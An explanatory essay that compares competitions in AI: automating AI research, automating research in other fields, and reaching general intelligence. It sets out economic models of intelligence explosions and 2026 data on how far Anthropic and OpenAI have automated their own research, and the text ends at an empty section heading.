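# Competing races in AI: automating AI research, automating research in other fields, and reaching general intelligence

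## Three competitions in AI and how they differ

Companies and governments are competing for several different things in artificial intelligence (AI). The most familiar is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Some of the companies that want AGI are also trying to build AI that does the work of their own researchers and so helps to build its successor. Drug companies, materials laboratories, chip designers and mathematicians are using AI to automate research in their own fields. Politicians and journalists tend to call all of this "the AI race", although the competitors, goals and pace differ a good deal.

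*Researcher in the Age of AI* (Khosravirad, 2026), a preprint for engineers, describes three competitions. The "Great Race" is the drive to automate AI research. The "Local Races" take place in every engineering field, as researchers adapt AI tools to problems in areas such as materials science and drug development. The "Final Race" is the pursuit of AGI. Plainer names would be the AI-research race, the domain races and the AGI race. The paper's categories overlap a little, because the Great Race also includes automating research and development in general, "as a consequence" of automating AI research, and some of the evidence for it comes from protein engineering, batteries and drug discovery. It seems better to separate automating AI research from automating other research, because whether the first leads to the second is an open question, and defining them as one race would assume that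 it does.

Khosravirad considers the AI-research race the most immediate and consequential of the three. He argues that AI researchers automate their own work first, so their gains compound, while other fields have to adapt tools built for other purposes. He thinks AGI still needs several fundamental breakthroughs. He also claims that AGI would turn intelligence into a commodity that many sellers offer at much the same price, and that competitive advantage would then move to physical infrastructure. By this he means chips and data centres, direct access to power generation, and test facilities that produce experimental data no rival has.

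He argues for both claims only briefly, and most of what follows tests them. The claims are also in some tension. If chips and power decide who comes out ahead after AGI, a company that automates its research first keeps its advantage only if it turns that lead into chips and power in time. Khosravirad thinks access to hardware is already replacing software capability as the main constraint. If so, this problem would arise well before AGI.

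### What AI research consists of

A modern AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model does well on large amounts of data or on practice tasks. Much of AI research is a search for ways to train better models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, describes modern science as largely choosing a direction, running experiments and sanity-checking the results, and AI research fits this description well.

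Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would help. She writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares the two on a set of test questions. If the change helps, she tries it on larger models, because changes that help small models often don't help large ones. If it still helps, it goes into the main training run, which can occupy a great many chips for weeks or months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort this work into six phases: decide what to work on, design the idea, build the code and datasets, run the training and tests, analyse the results, and communicate them. A failure in any phase can hold up the whole loop, so AI that only writes code faster will speed up research until another phase becomes the bottleneck.

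Compute is the hardware, and the running time on it, that companies use to train models, run them and test ideas about them. Small experiments and large training runs draw on the same limited supply. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI progress depends on compute, data and research work, and that AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work. Linch compares this to the wartime physicists at Los Alamos, who would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time by thinking twice as fast. How much compute limits progress also matters for the software feedback loop, the possibility that AI improves the methods of AI, and the better AI improves them further, without new chips.

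Still, some experiments are very quick. AI Engineer (2026), which runs a conference for people who build AI software, published results from a start-up called Recursive. Its automated research system entered a contest to train a small language model the fastest. After 83 record-setting human contributions, the record was 79.7 seconds, and the system cut it to 77.5. A gain of about 3% on a very small model is weak evidence about research at the frontier. But a system working on such a problem can find out within minutes whether an idea works, which is rarely possible in other sciences.

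### What makes a competition a race

A competition is a race to the extent that being first brings a reward that being good or widely used does not. Two inventors seeking the same patent are in a race because the slower one may get nothing. Restaurants on the same street also compete, but the better one can win the customers even if it opened later.

On this test, much of AI competition looks more like the restaurants. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the word "race" implies a finish line and a lasting prize, and that AI has neither. Knowledge leaks out through published papers, staff who change employers, and rivals who train their models on a leader's outputs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. The release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese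 company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. AI products also have few network effects, meaning that a product does not become much more useful as more people use it, so an early lead in customers gives little protection.

Arbel and Tokson, who criticize race talk, allow one possible exception, AI that improves itself and so compounds its owner's advantage. They doubt that this would last, since returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the limits. Their exception is the competition to automate AI research, which puts them fairly close to Khosravirad's ranking. If any of the three competitions is a race in the strict sense, it is most likely this one. Their best example of leakage also concerns a publicly released product, whereas a company could keep a system that automates its own research entirely in-house, where rivals would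 learn less from it.

There is more dispute about whether reaching AGI first brings a reward. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the US government as treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. *Keep the Future Human*, a critique of the pursuit of AGI, traces the competition to the racers' belief that intelligence is power and that they will be the ones to hold it. Gwern questions the value of being first in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asking what a country that reached AGI a year or two before its rival would do next. If it stood by while the rival caught up, it would have gained little from winning. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, sees no clear end point and no prize for coming first. He would rather talk about winning "the AI future", which includes getting companies and workers to use the technology.

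In the races to automate research in other fields, the advantage of being first depends on the field. The first to find a proof gets the credit, and the first to find a molecule gets the patent, but the reward for a cheaper battery goes mostly to the firm that can manufacture it well.

### The three compared

| | AI-research race | Domain races | AGI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI takes over | The work of AI researchers and engineers | Research and development in one field, such as drugs, materials, chips or mathematics | Most of the cognitive work that people do |
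| Who competes | Leading AI companies, and start-ups such as Recursive | Established firms in each field, universities, specialist start-ups, AI companies | Leading AI companies, with the US and Chinese governments behind them |
| What counts as winning | Having AI that carries on AI research with little human help before rivals do | Reaching a particular proof, patent or working product first, many times over | No agreed test; often AI that outperforms people at most valuable work |
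| How quickly results come back | Minutes for a small experiment, weeks or months for a large training run | Days for some mathematics, years for a drug that needs trials in people | No single result; evidence builds up as models take on more kinds of work |
| What is scarce | Compute for experiments, and judgment about which to run | Laboratories, experimental data, trial patients, regulators' approval | Compute and energy, and perhaps ideas that nobody has had yet |
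| What the winner gets | Faster AI progress, which may compound | Discoveries and products in one field | Cheap cognitive labour for every field, for as long as rivals lack it |

The race to automate AI research has the clearest declared goals. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies competing in it. OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which it says it did, and aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26% of the company's model research and development, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). "Leads" here means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

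Companies want to automate AI research mainly for what it would lead to. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, the leading company concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat both its American competitors and China. In that scenario, the race to automate AI research is a means of winning the AGI race, and much of the industry probably sees it that way.

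No single domain race offers a prize this large, but automating many fields together might. AI that accelerates research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). How soon a field speeds up depends partly on how its researchers check their answers. Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, used its research system to work on a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. According to Clark, the system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. No equivalent program can check a new drug. The start-up's system ran on an Anthropic model that the public cannot use, so competitors in a domain race may depend on what competitors in the AI-research race choose to share.

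The AGI race has the least definite goal of the three. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no common definition of either "AGI" or "race". Most definitions of AGI describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person, with some autonomy. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by Ajeya Cotra of METR in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence), and people already disagree about whether existing models meet that definition.

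### How to tell when a race is over

Because such definitions are imprecise, Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, proposes three thresholds that apply to any sector of the economy. They depend on *H*, the share of a sector's output that would disappear if all the people stopped working in it, and *M*, the share that would disappear if all the machines, including AI, were gone.

- **Adequacy** is the first time *H* drops below 100%. Machines can just barely keep the sector going by themselves.
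- **Parity** is the first time *M* is larger than *H*. Losing the AI would now hurt more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first time *H* drops below zero. Output would rise if the people left.

Farming has not even reached adequacy. Without people, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle, so *H* is 100%, as it was in the year 1000. *M* is also very high, since yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to work like medieval peasants. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning each needs the other to be useful. A sector can therefore depend on machines for nearly all its output and still produce nothing without people.

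Chess is at the other end. Someone who wanted to win the most games per dollar would use computers alone, because a human partner costs money and can at best agree with the computer's every move.

Anthropic's 26% measures the share of work that Claude leads while people supervise, but *H* depends on what would happen without those people, so the figure does not place the company on this scale. If people left a laboratory where AI led 90% of the work, research might still stop because of the other 10%. Cotra judged in 2026 that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, and that agents left to themselves would get hopelessly stuck within weeks, though she did not think this was obvious. Adequacy will be hard to spot in any case, because no company would hand its research to AI as soon as the AI might barely cope.

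For the AI-research race, parity seems the more useful threshold, because from then on a company's progress owes more to its AI than to its staff. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, which she places somewhat beyond parity. None of these thresholds identifies a winner, because several companies might reach parity within a few months of each other. How much advantage a few months' lead gave would then matter more than who got there first. Cotra expects AI research and AI production to set the pace for other sectors. AI production includes the chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. Khosravirad's two claims concern roughly the same two sectors.

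### Other ways to divide the field

Other analysts start from what countries do with AI. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of their July 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, count five races between the United States and China: to innovate, which for them is the race to AGI; to bring AI into national security organisations; to bring it into the economy; to build the chips, data centres and technical standards that other countries rely on; and a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both sides should avoid. A country could reach the frontier first and still lose because others use the technology better, a danger that is clear from their list but not from Khosravirad's. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026), contrasts the American pursuit of AGI with three priorities of Chinese companies: efficiency (more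 performance from less compute), adoption, and physical integration (putting AI into cars, phones and robots). His categories show that the competition over physical industry has begun before AGI exists. In testimony that Brookings published in April 2026, Chan said that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered, so which country appears to be ahead depends partly on the choice of categories. Khosravirad's scheme leaves out countries and includes little about adoption, but it separates the kinds of work that AI might take over, so one can ask whether success at automating AI research brings success in the other two competitions.

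## How automated AI research could speed itself up

If the software feedback loop is strong enough, a company that automates AI research will make progress at an accelerating rate even if it buys no more chips. Whether the loop is strong enough depends on a few quantities that economists have only begun to measure.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company's models can do everything its researchers do. The company runs many copies of its best model, and some of their experiments lead to improvements. Some improvements make the model more efficient. If the new model needs half as much computation to do the same work, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Other improvements make the model more capable, so each copy can do work that earlier models did badly or not at all. The company then uses this larger and more capable workforce to look for the next improvement, and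 the process repeats.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, focuses on explosions driven by software alone. A company can deploy a better model almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

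Full automation would enormously enlarge the research workforce even before it produced any better AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level models will need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that no hardware is used to serve customers. No company has fully automated its AI research yet, although AI writes most of the code at the leading ones.

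### When progress accelerates

A bigger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two systems, which together write two papers a month. The next doubling needs more than two papers, and it takes less time than the first only if it needs fewer than four.

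| Efficiency doubling | Systems at work | Papers needed if each doubling is 3 times as hard | Months taken | Papers needed if each doubling is 1.5 times as hard | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the difficulty less than doubles and slows down if it more than doubles. In the accelerating case, the intervals shrink so fast that they total only eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. In reality, some limit would prevent that.

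The same reasoning works without papers. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour, human or artificial. Economists who study innovation often assume that

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *L*ᵃ × *S*⁻ᵇ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra researchers help. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if they duplicate one another's work, *a* is lower. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *b* is 1, a team of fixed size progresses half as fast once the software is twice as good.

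While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to hold the pace steady. Doubling research effort, *L*, multiplies the pace by 2ᵃ, which offsets the slowdown from *a*/*b* doublings of software efficiency, *S*. The ratio *a*/*b* is the returns to research effort, *r*, or the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

With full automation the company no longer has to hire. If the stock of chips is fixed, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *S*. Putting *S* in place of *L* gives

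growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*ᵃ × *S*⁻ᵇ = *S*ᵃ⁻ᵇ

Progress therefore accelerates if *a* is larger than *b*, that is, if *r* is above 1. It continues at a constant rate if *r* is exactly 1 and slows if *r* is below 1.

Suppose *b* is 1. If *r* is 1.5, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of *S*, so it doubles each time software becomes four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.7, the growth rate is proportional to *S* to the power −0.3, so it halves each time software becomes ten times as efficient.

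AI software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson imagine that full automation cuts the time for the first doubling to one month. They hold *a* at 1 and let *b* vary, so their figures differ slightly from the example above. With *r* at 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and AI software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. With *r* at 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

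### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* before anyone automates research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative effort doubled twice, *r* is 1.5. Ho and Whitfill made this comparison for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

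*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This estimate also relies on computer vision, so it is hardly independent confirmation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares published estimates, including one of 0.83 for computer chess. Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1.

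The data behind these numbers are poor. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on weaker evidence than most people realise, and argue that experiments would be the best way to improve that evidence. They measure research effort by counting the different people who published papers in a field. This misses researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas carried over, which biases the estimate if those fields grew at a different rate.

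A more serious difficulty is that compute grew rapidly over the whole period. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Its benefits may therefore owe more to the growth in compute than to the research that produced it. If so, *r* would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson first estimated *r* at about 1 to 4, then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for this reason. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming that AI research was fully automated, hardware stayed fixed and nobody deliberately slowed progress.

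Most estimates also measure how efficiently companies can train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Eth and Davidson think counting these could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. It is hard to say which error is larger.

Chan and colleagues nevertheless use the Ho and Whitfill estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, *a* is 1.40 and *b* is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, as doublings of training efficiency do now, the first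 nine take about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation assumes full automation from the start, constant values of *a* and *b*, and no shortage of compute or data. It also assumes that more capable models do the work of proportionally more researchers, which nobody has shown. It is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump from thousands of researchers to millions.

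However, the value of *a* looks too high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists usually assume that *a* is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Halving both *a* and *b* would leave *r* unchanged, but the tenfold pace would then arrive after about 32 months instead of 17. Even with a precise estimate of *r*, we would therefore know only whether progress accelerates. A company trying to judge how long its rivals have to catch up needs to know *a* and *b* separately.

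### Diminishing returns, experiments and data

Estimates of the returns to research effort already account for diminishing returns, but only at the rate seen in the past. Returns must eventually diminish faster, because a given set of chips can only do so much. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human ability. Rough estimates put the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood at about 10²⁴ operations, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly 10²⁶. This suggests that companies could make training about a hundred times as efficient and still only match the brain. The comparison does not show how hard those improvements would be to find.

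Compute for experiments seems a more serious obstacle. A million AI researchers would have many ideas but would have to test them on the same chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input (here, researchers) can replace another (compute). At 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. Between 0 and 1, extra researchers help, but only up to a limit. Above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

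In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour using two measures of compute. With all research compute as the input, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily. With frontier-scale experiments as the input, they found −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is indistinguishable from zero.

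The two specifications differ over how large an experiment has to be to be informative. If small experiments are enough, better software lets the same chips run both more AI researchers and more experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that if algorithms improved until a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But if the leading models are enormous by then, researchers may learn very little about them from experiments on something as small as GPT-3. In that case, better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but they would also make the leading models larger, and useful experiments would have to grow with them. A fixed stock of chips would then support about the same number of useful experiments however good the software became.

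Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can predict results in large models, and say that more data are needed. Before it trained GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of the model's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. But many changes that help small models do nothing for large ones. AI researchers might also get more from each experiment by finding bugs beforehand and stopping a run as soon as its result is clear, or use methods that need little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. Eth and Davidson accept that such workarounds could slow progress substantially.

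The truth may lie between the two estimates. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a standard formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, working with today's compute, would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That limit assumes an elasticity of about 0.83 and is very sensitive to it. If labour and compute carry equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 lowers the limit to twofold. The disagreement matters because a thirtyfold speed-up would still compress more than two years of progress into a month, while a twofold one would not be an explosion.

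Data could run short too. Models have learned mainly from internet text and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, and experts may struggle to write useful examples for a system that outperforms them. In mathematics and coding, companies increasingly have models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research well because experiments are quick, whereas feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive. A shortage of data might therefore slow AI research less than it slows the use of AI in other sciences.

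### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

The derivation above assumed that AI could do all the research. Until it can, the tasks left to people may slow the research as a whole. But Eth and Davidson note that if AI does 95% of the work, the human researchers can all move to the remaining 5%, which then gets 20 times as much of their attention as before. In a model that includes both software and hardware, Davidson and colleagues (2026) found that sufficiently fast automation could in principle set off an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

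Tadepalli models this period of partial automation. He divides research into many tasks, all of which have to be done, and distinguishes between capability, the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work that a given amount of compute yields on those tasks. He objects to the usual practice of adding up research labour as if it were all of one kind. That practice implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

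Suppose first that AI can do 90% of research tasks and keeps getting cheaper to run, but never learns the rest. People move to the other 10%, and research speeds up until their work becomes the bottleneck. The limit depends on how well extra AI work on the 90% can make up for scarce human work on the 10%. If it can't at all, research output stops rising at ten times what the same people could produce without AI. At Tadepalli's central value for this substitution, it stops at about 370 times. Because output is capped and ideas keep getting harder to find, progress eventually slows.

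Now suppose that AI keeps learning new tasks but never needs less computing power to run. The company has the same chips, so it has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Its total workforce is limited to its people plus the AI labour that the chips supply, and a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress as new ideas get harder to find. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if the returns for efficiency and capability are both above 1, and the lower of the two determines the pace in the long run.

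Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is the annual growth of AI efficiency divided by the annual growth of research staff at leading laboratories, both in logarithmic terms. Efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year, or two and a half times, and staff by about 0.86. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Acceleration requires a factor of at least 2.

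Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. From 2023, it doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combines this with an estimate of how research work is divided between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He then attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to extra compute. This gives a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

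His estimate of how work is spread across long tasks is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would cut the share automated at each doubling to about 30%, though the return would still be nearly 1.4. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. But Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about three months, and faster growth in capability would strengthen the condition that already looks more likely to hold.

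Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that used different values for the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data cannot support such an estimate. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

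Estimates of efficiency growth vary by a factor of ten or more. The lowest comes from a study of progress between 2012 and 2023, which attributed nearly all the gains to methods that work much better at large scale. Only a 2.6-fold improvement was independent of scale. Used alone, this figure would put the return on efficiency at about 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic, because a company with a huge but fixed stock of chips could keep finding methods that work at that size. But it does show that the return depends heavily on whether past progress came from researchers or from the growing supply of compute. This question can't be settled with Tadepalli's model, which includes compute for running AI researchers but not for experiments.

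In *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (July 2026) also distinguish capability from efficiency, but they try to measure the overall strength of the feedback directly instead of deriving it from a list of tasks. Their threshold is self-sustaining acceleration, the point at which AI can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Drawing on this work, Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. A better estimate would require figures, which outsiders rarely see, on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

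### Training time and the shape of growth

Even if both conditions hold, a company has to train each new model before it can use it, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Companies can reduce this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, Eth and Davidson suggest that a company might use a thirtyfold gain to train a model in a third of the time with ten times the effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the run before, all the runs together take less than 20 months, however many there are. If each takes 75% as long, the total is less than eight months. Shortening the runs uses up some of the efficiency gains, so capabilities improve more slowly.

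Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this timing largely determines the shape of the growth. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. Equations like the one for *S* above leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous, and whenever progress accelerates they predict infinite progress at a definite date. But a company goes round the loop one trip at a time. If each trip takes at least a month, for example, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of progress. Growth can then be faster than exponential, with a growth rate that keeps rising, but it cannot become infinite. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for 1 + *a* − *b*.)

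Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the generation time, the time between one AI generation and the next, shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the steps instead took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they would also shrink towards zero, but their total would have no limit. Progress would then not become infinite by any date, however large the gain at each step. Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies can keep reducing the generation time indefinitely. An agent can redesign its own tools in seconds, but it soon reaches the limit of what better tools can do for an unchanged model.

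Training time is a reason to be careful with the 17-month calculation. Its ninth doubling takes only about 16 days, far less than a large training run takes now. To keep that pace, the company would have to find most of its later improvements without training a model from scratch, or make training much faster.

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI took over the research, the generation time would fall and the growth rate would climb. Once the generation time reached its minimum, progress would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as AI approached some limit. That limit might come from the algorithms, the training data or the hardware, and AI might reach it well before any limit on intelligence itself.

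During the second of these phases, it would be hard to tell how far the acceleration would go. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth could then level off or keep accelerating for a long time. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much room for acceleration remained. He also points out that the danger would exist even without acceleration. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a company would still make a decade of progress every year.

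## How much of AI research is automated now

Most of the calculations above start from full automation, which no company has reached. At the leading companies, AI writes most of the code and completes a smaller but fast-growing share of research tasks, while people still decide what to work on.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data come from benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, and that these mainly test software engineering. They want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of people. Companies publish little of this, but during 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released a good deal of other internal data, and METR sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks.

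### Share of the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved and merged into its main codebase, measured in lines. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. People typed only part of the rest, because Anthropic's tracking software misses some of Claude's code and other programs generated some automatically. If scripts and experimental code are included, Anthropic's leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more.

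The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for four years, so Claude did not save the company four years of work.

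Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more research an eightfold increase in code represents. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could complete only twice as many projects and so write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase suggests either that the other work limits output less strictly than this or that each project now uses far more code. Kwa (2026) concludes from several economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. One reader replied that people can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. If AI research is similar, much of the extra code goes into ideas that fail.

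### Share of the work

Writing code is only part of AI research, so Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks across the six phases that OpenAI adopted for its own report. The paper is named after a US database that breaks about a thousand occupations down into tasks. Epoch's staff rated each task on the AI list by how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
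|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work as before |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

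Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that AI systems might eventually make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. "Leads" corresponds to a rating of 4. The increase is very fast, but the threshold could exaggerate it, because a small improvement could move a whole task into the "leads" category if Claude already did most of it under close direction. In an earlier Anthropic staff study, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work. They meant handing over a task without checking the result, which is closer to a rating of 5, so the two figures do not form a trend.

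OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August 2026, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. As recently as May, agents had run for less time in total than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Running time doesn't measure how much the agents accomplished, because time spent on a failed approach counts the same as time spent solving a problem.

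OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch's categories. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share. Counting text probably understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer words than the code for it. Still, OpenAI says people set its priorities and decide which results to pursue.

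OpenAI used another AI system to classify researchers' agent sessions by outcome and by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's test is stricter, because its classifier (a Claude model) counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without correction. By that standard, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26% half a year earlier. Staff at both companies choose which tasks to hand over, so success rates can also change as they learn what agents are good at.

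OpenAI bases its statement that it met its September goal of an automated research intern on the same measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the goal in 2025, The Decoder described the intern as a system designed to significantly accelerate human research. The later definition is about what the system can do, so a system could meet it without speeding up research much.

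### Length of task

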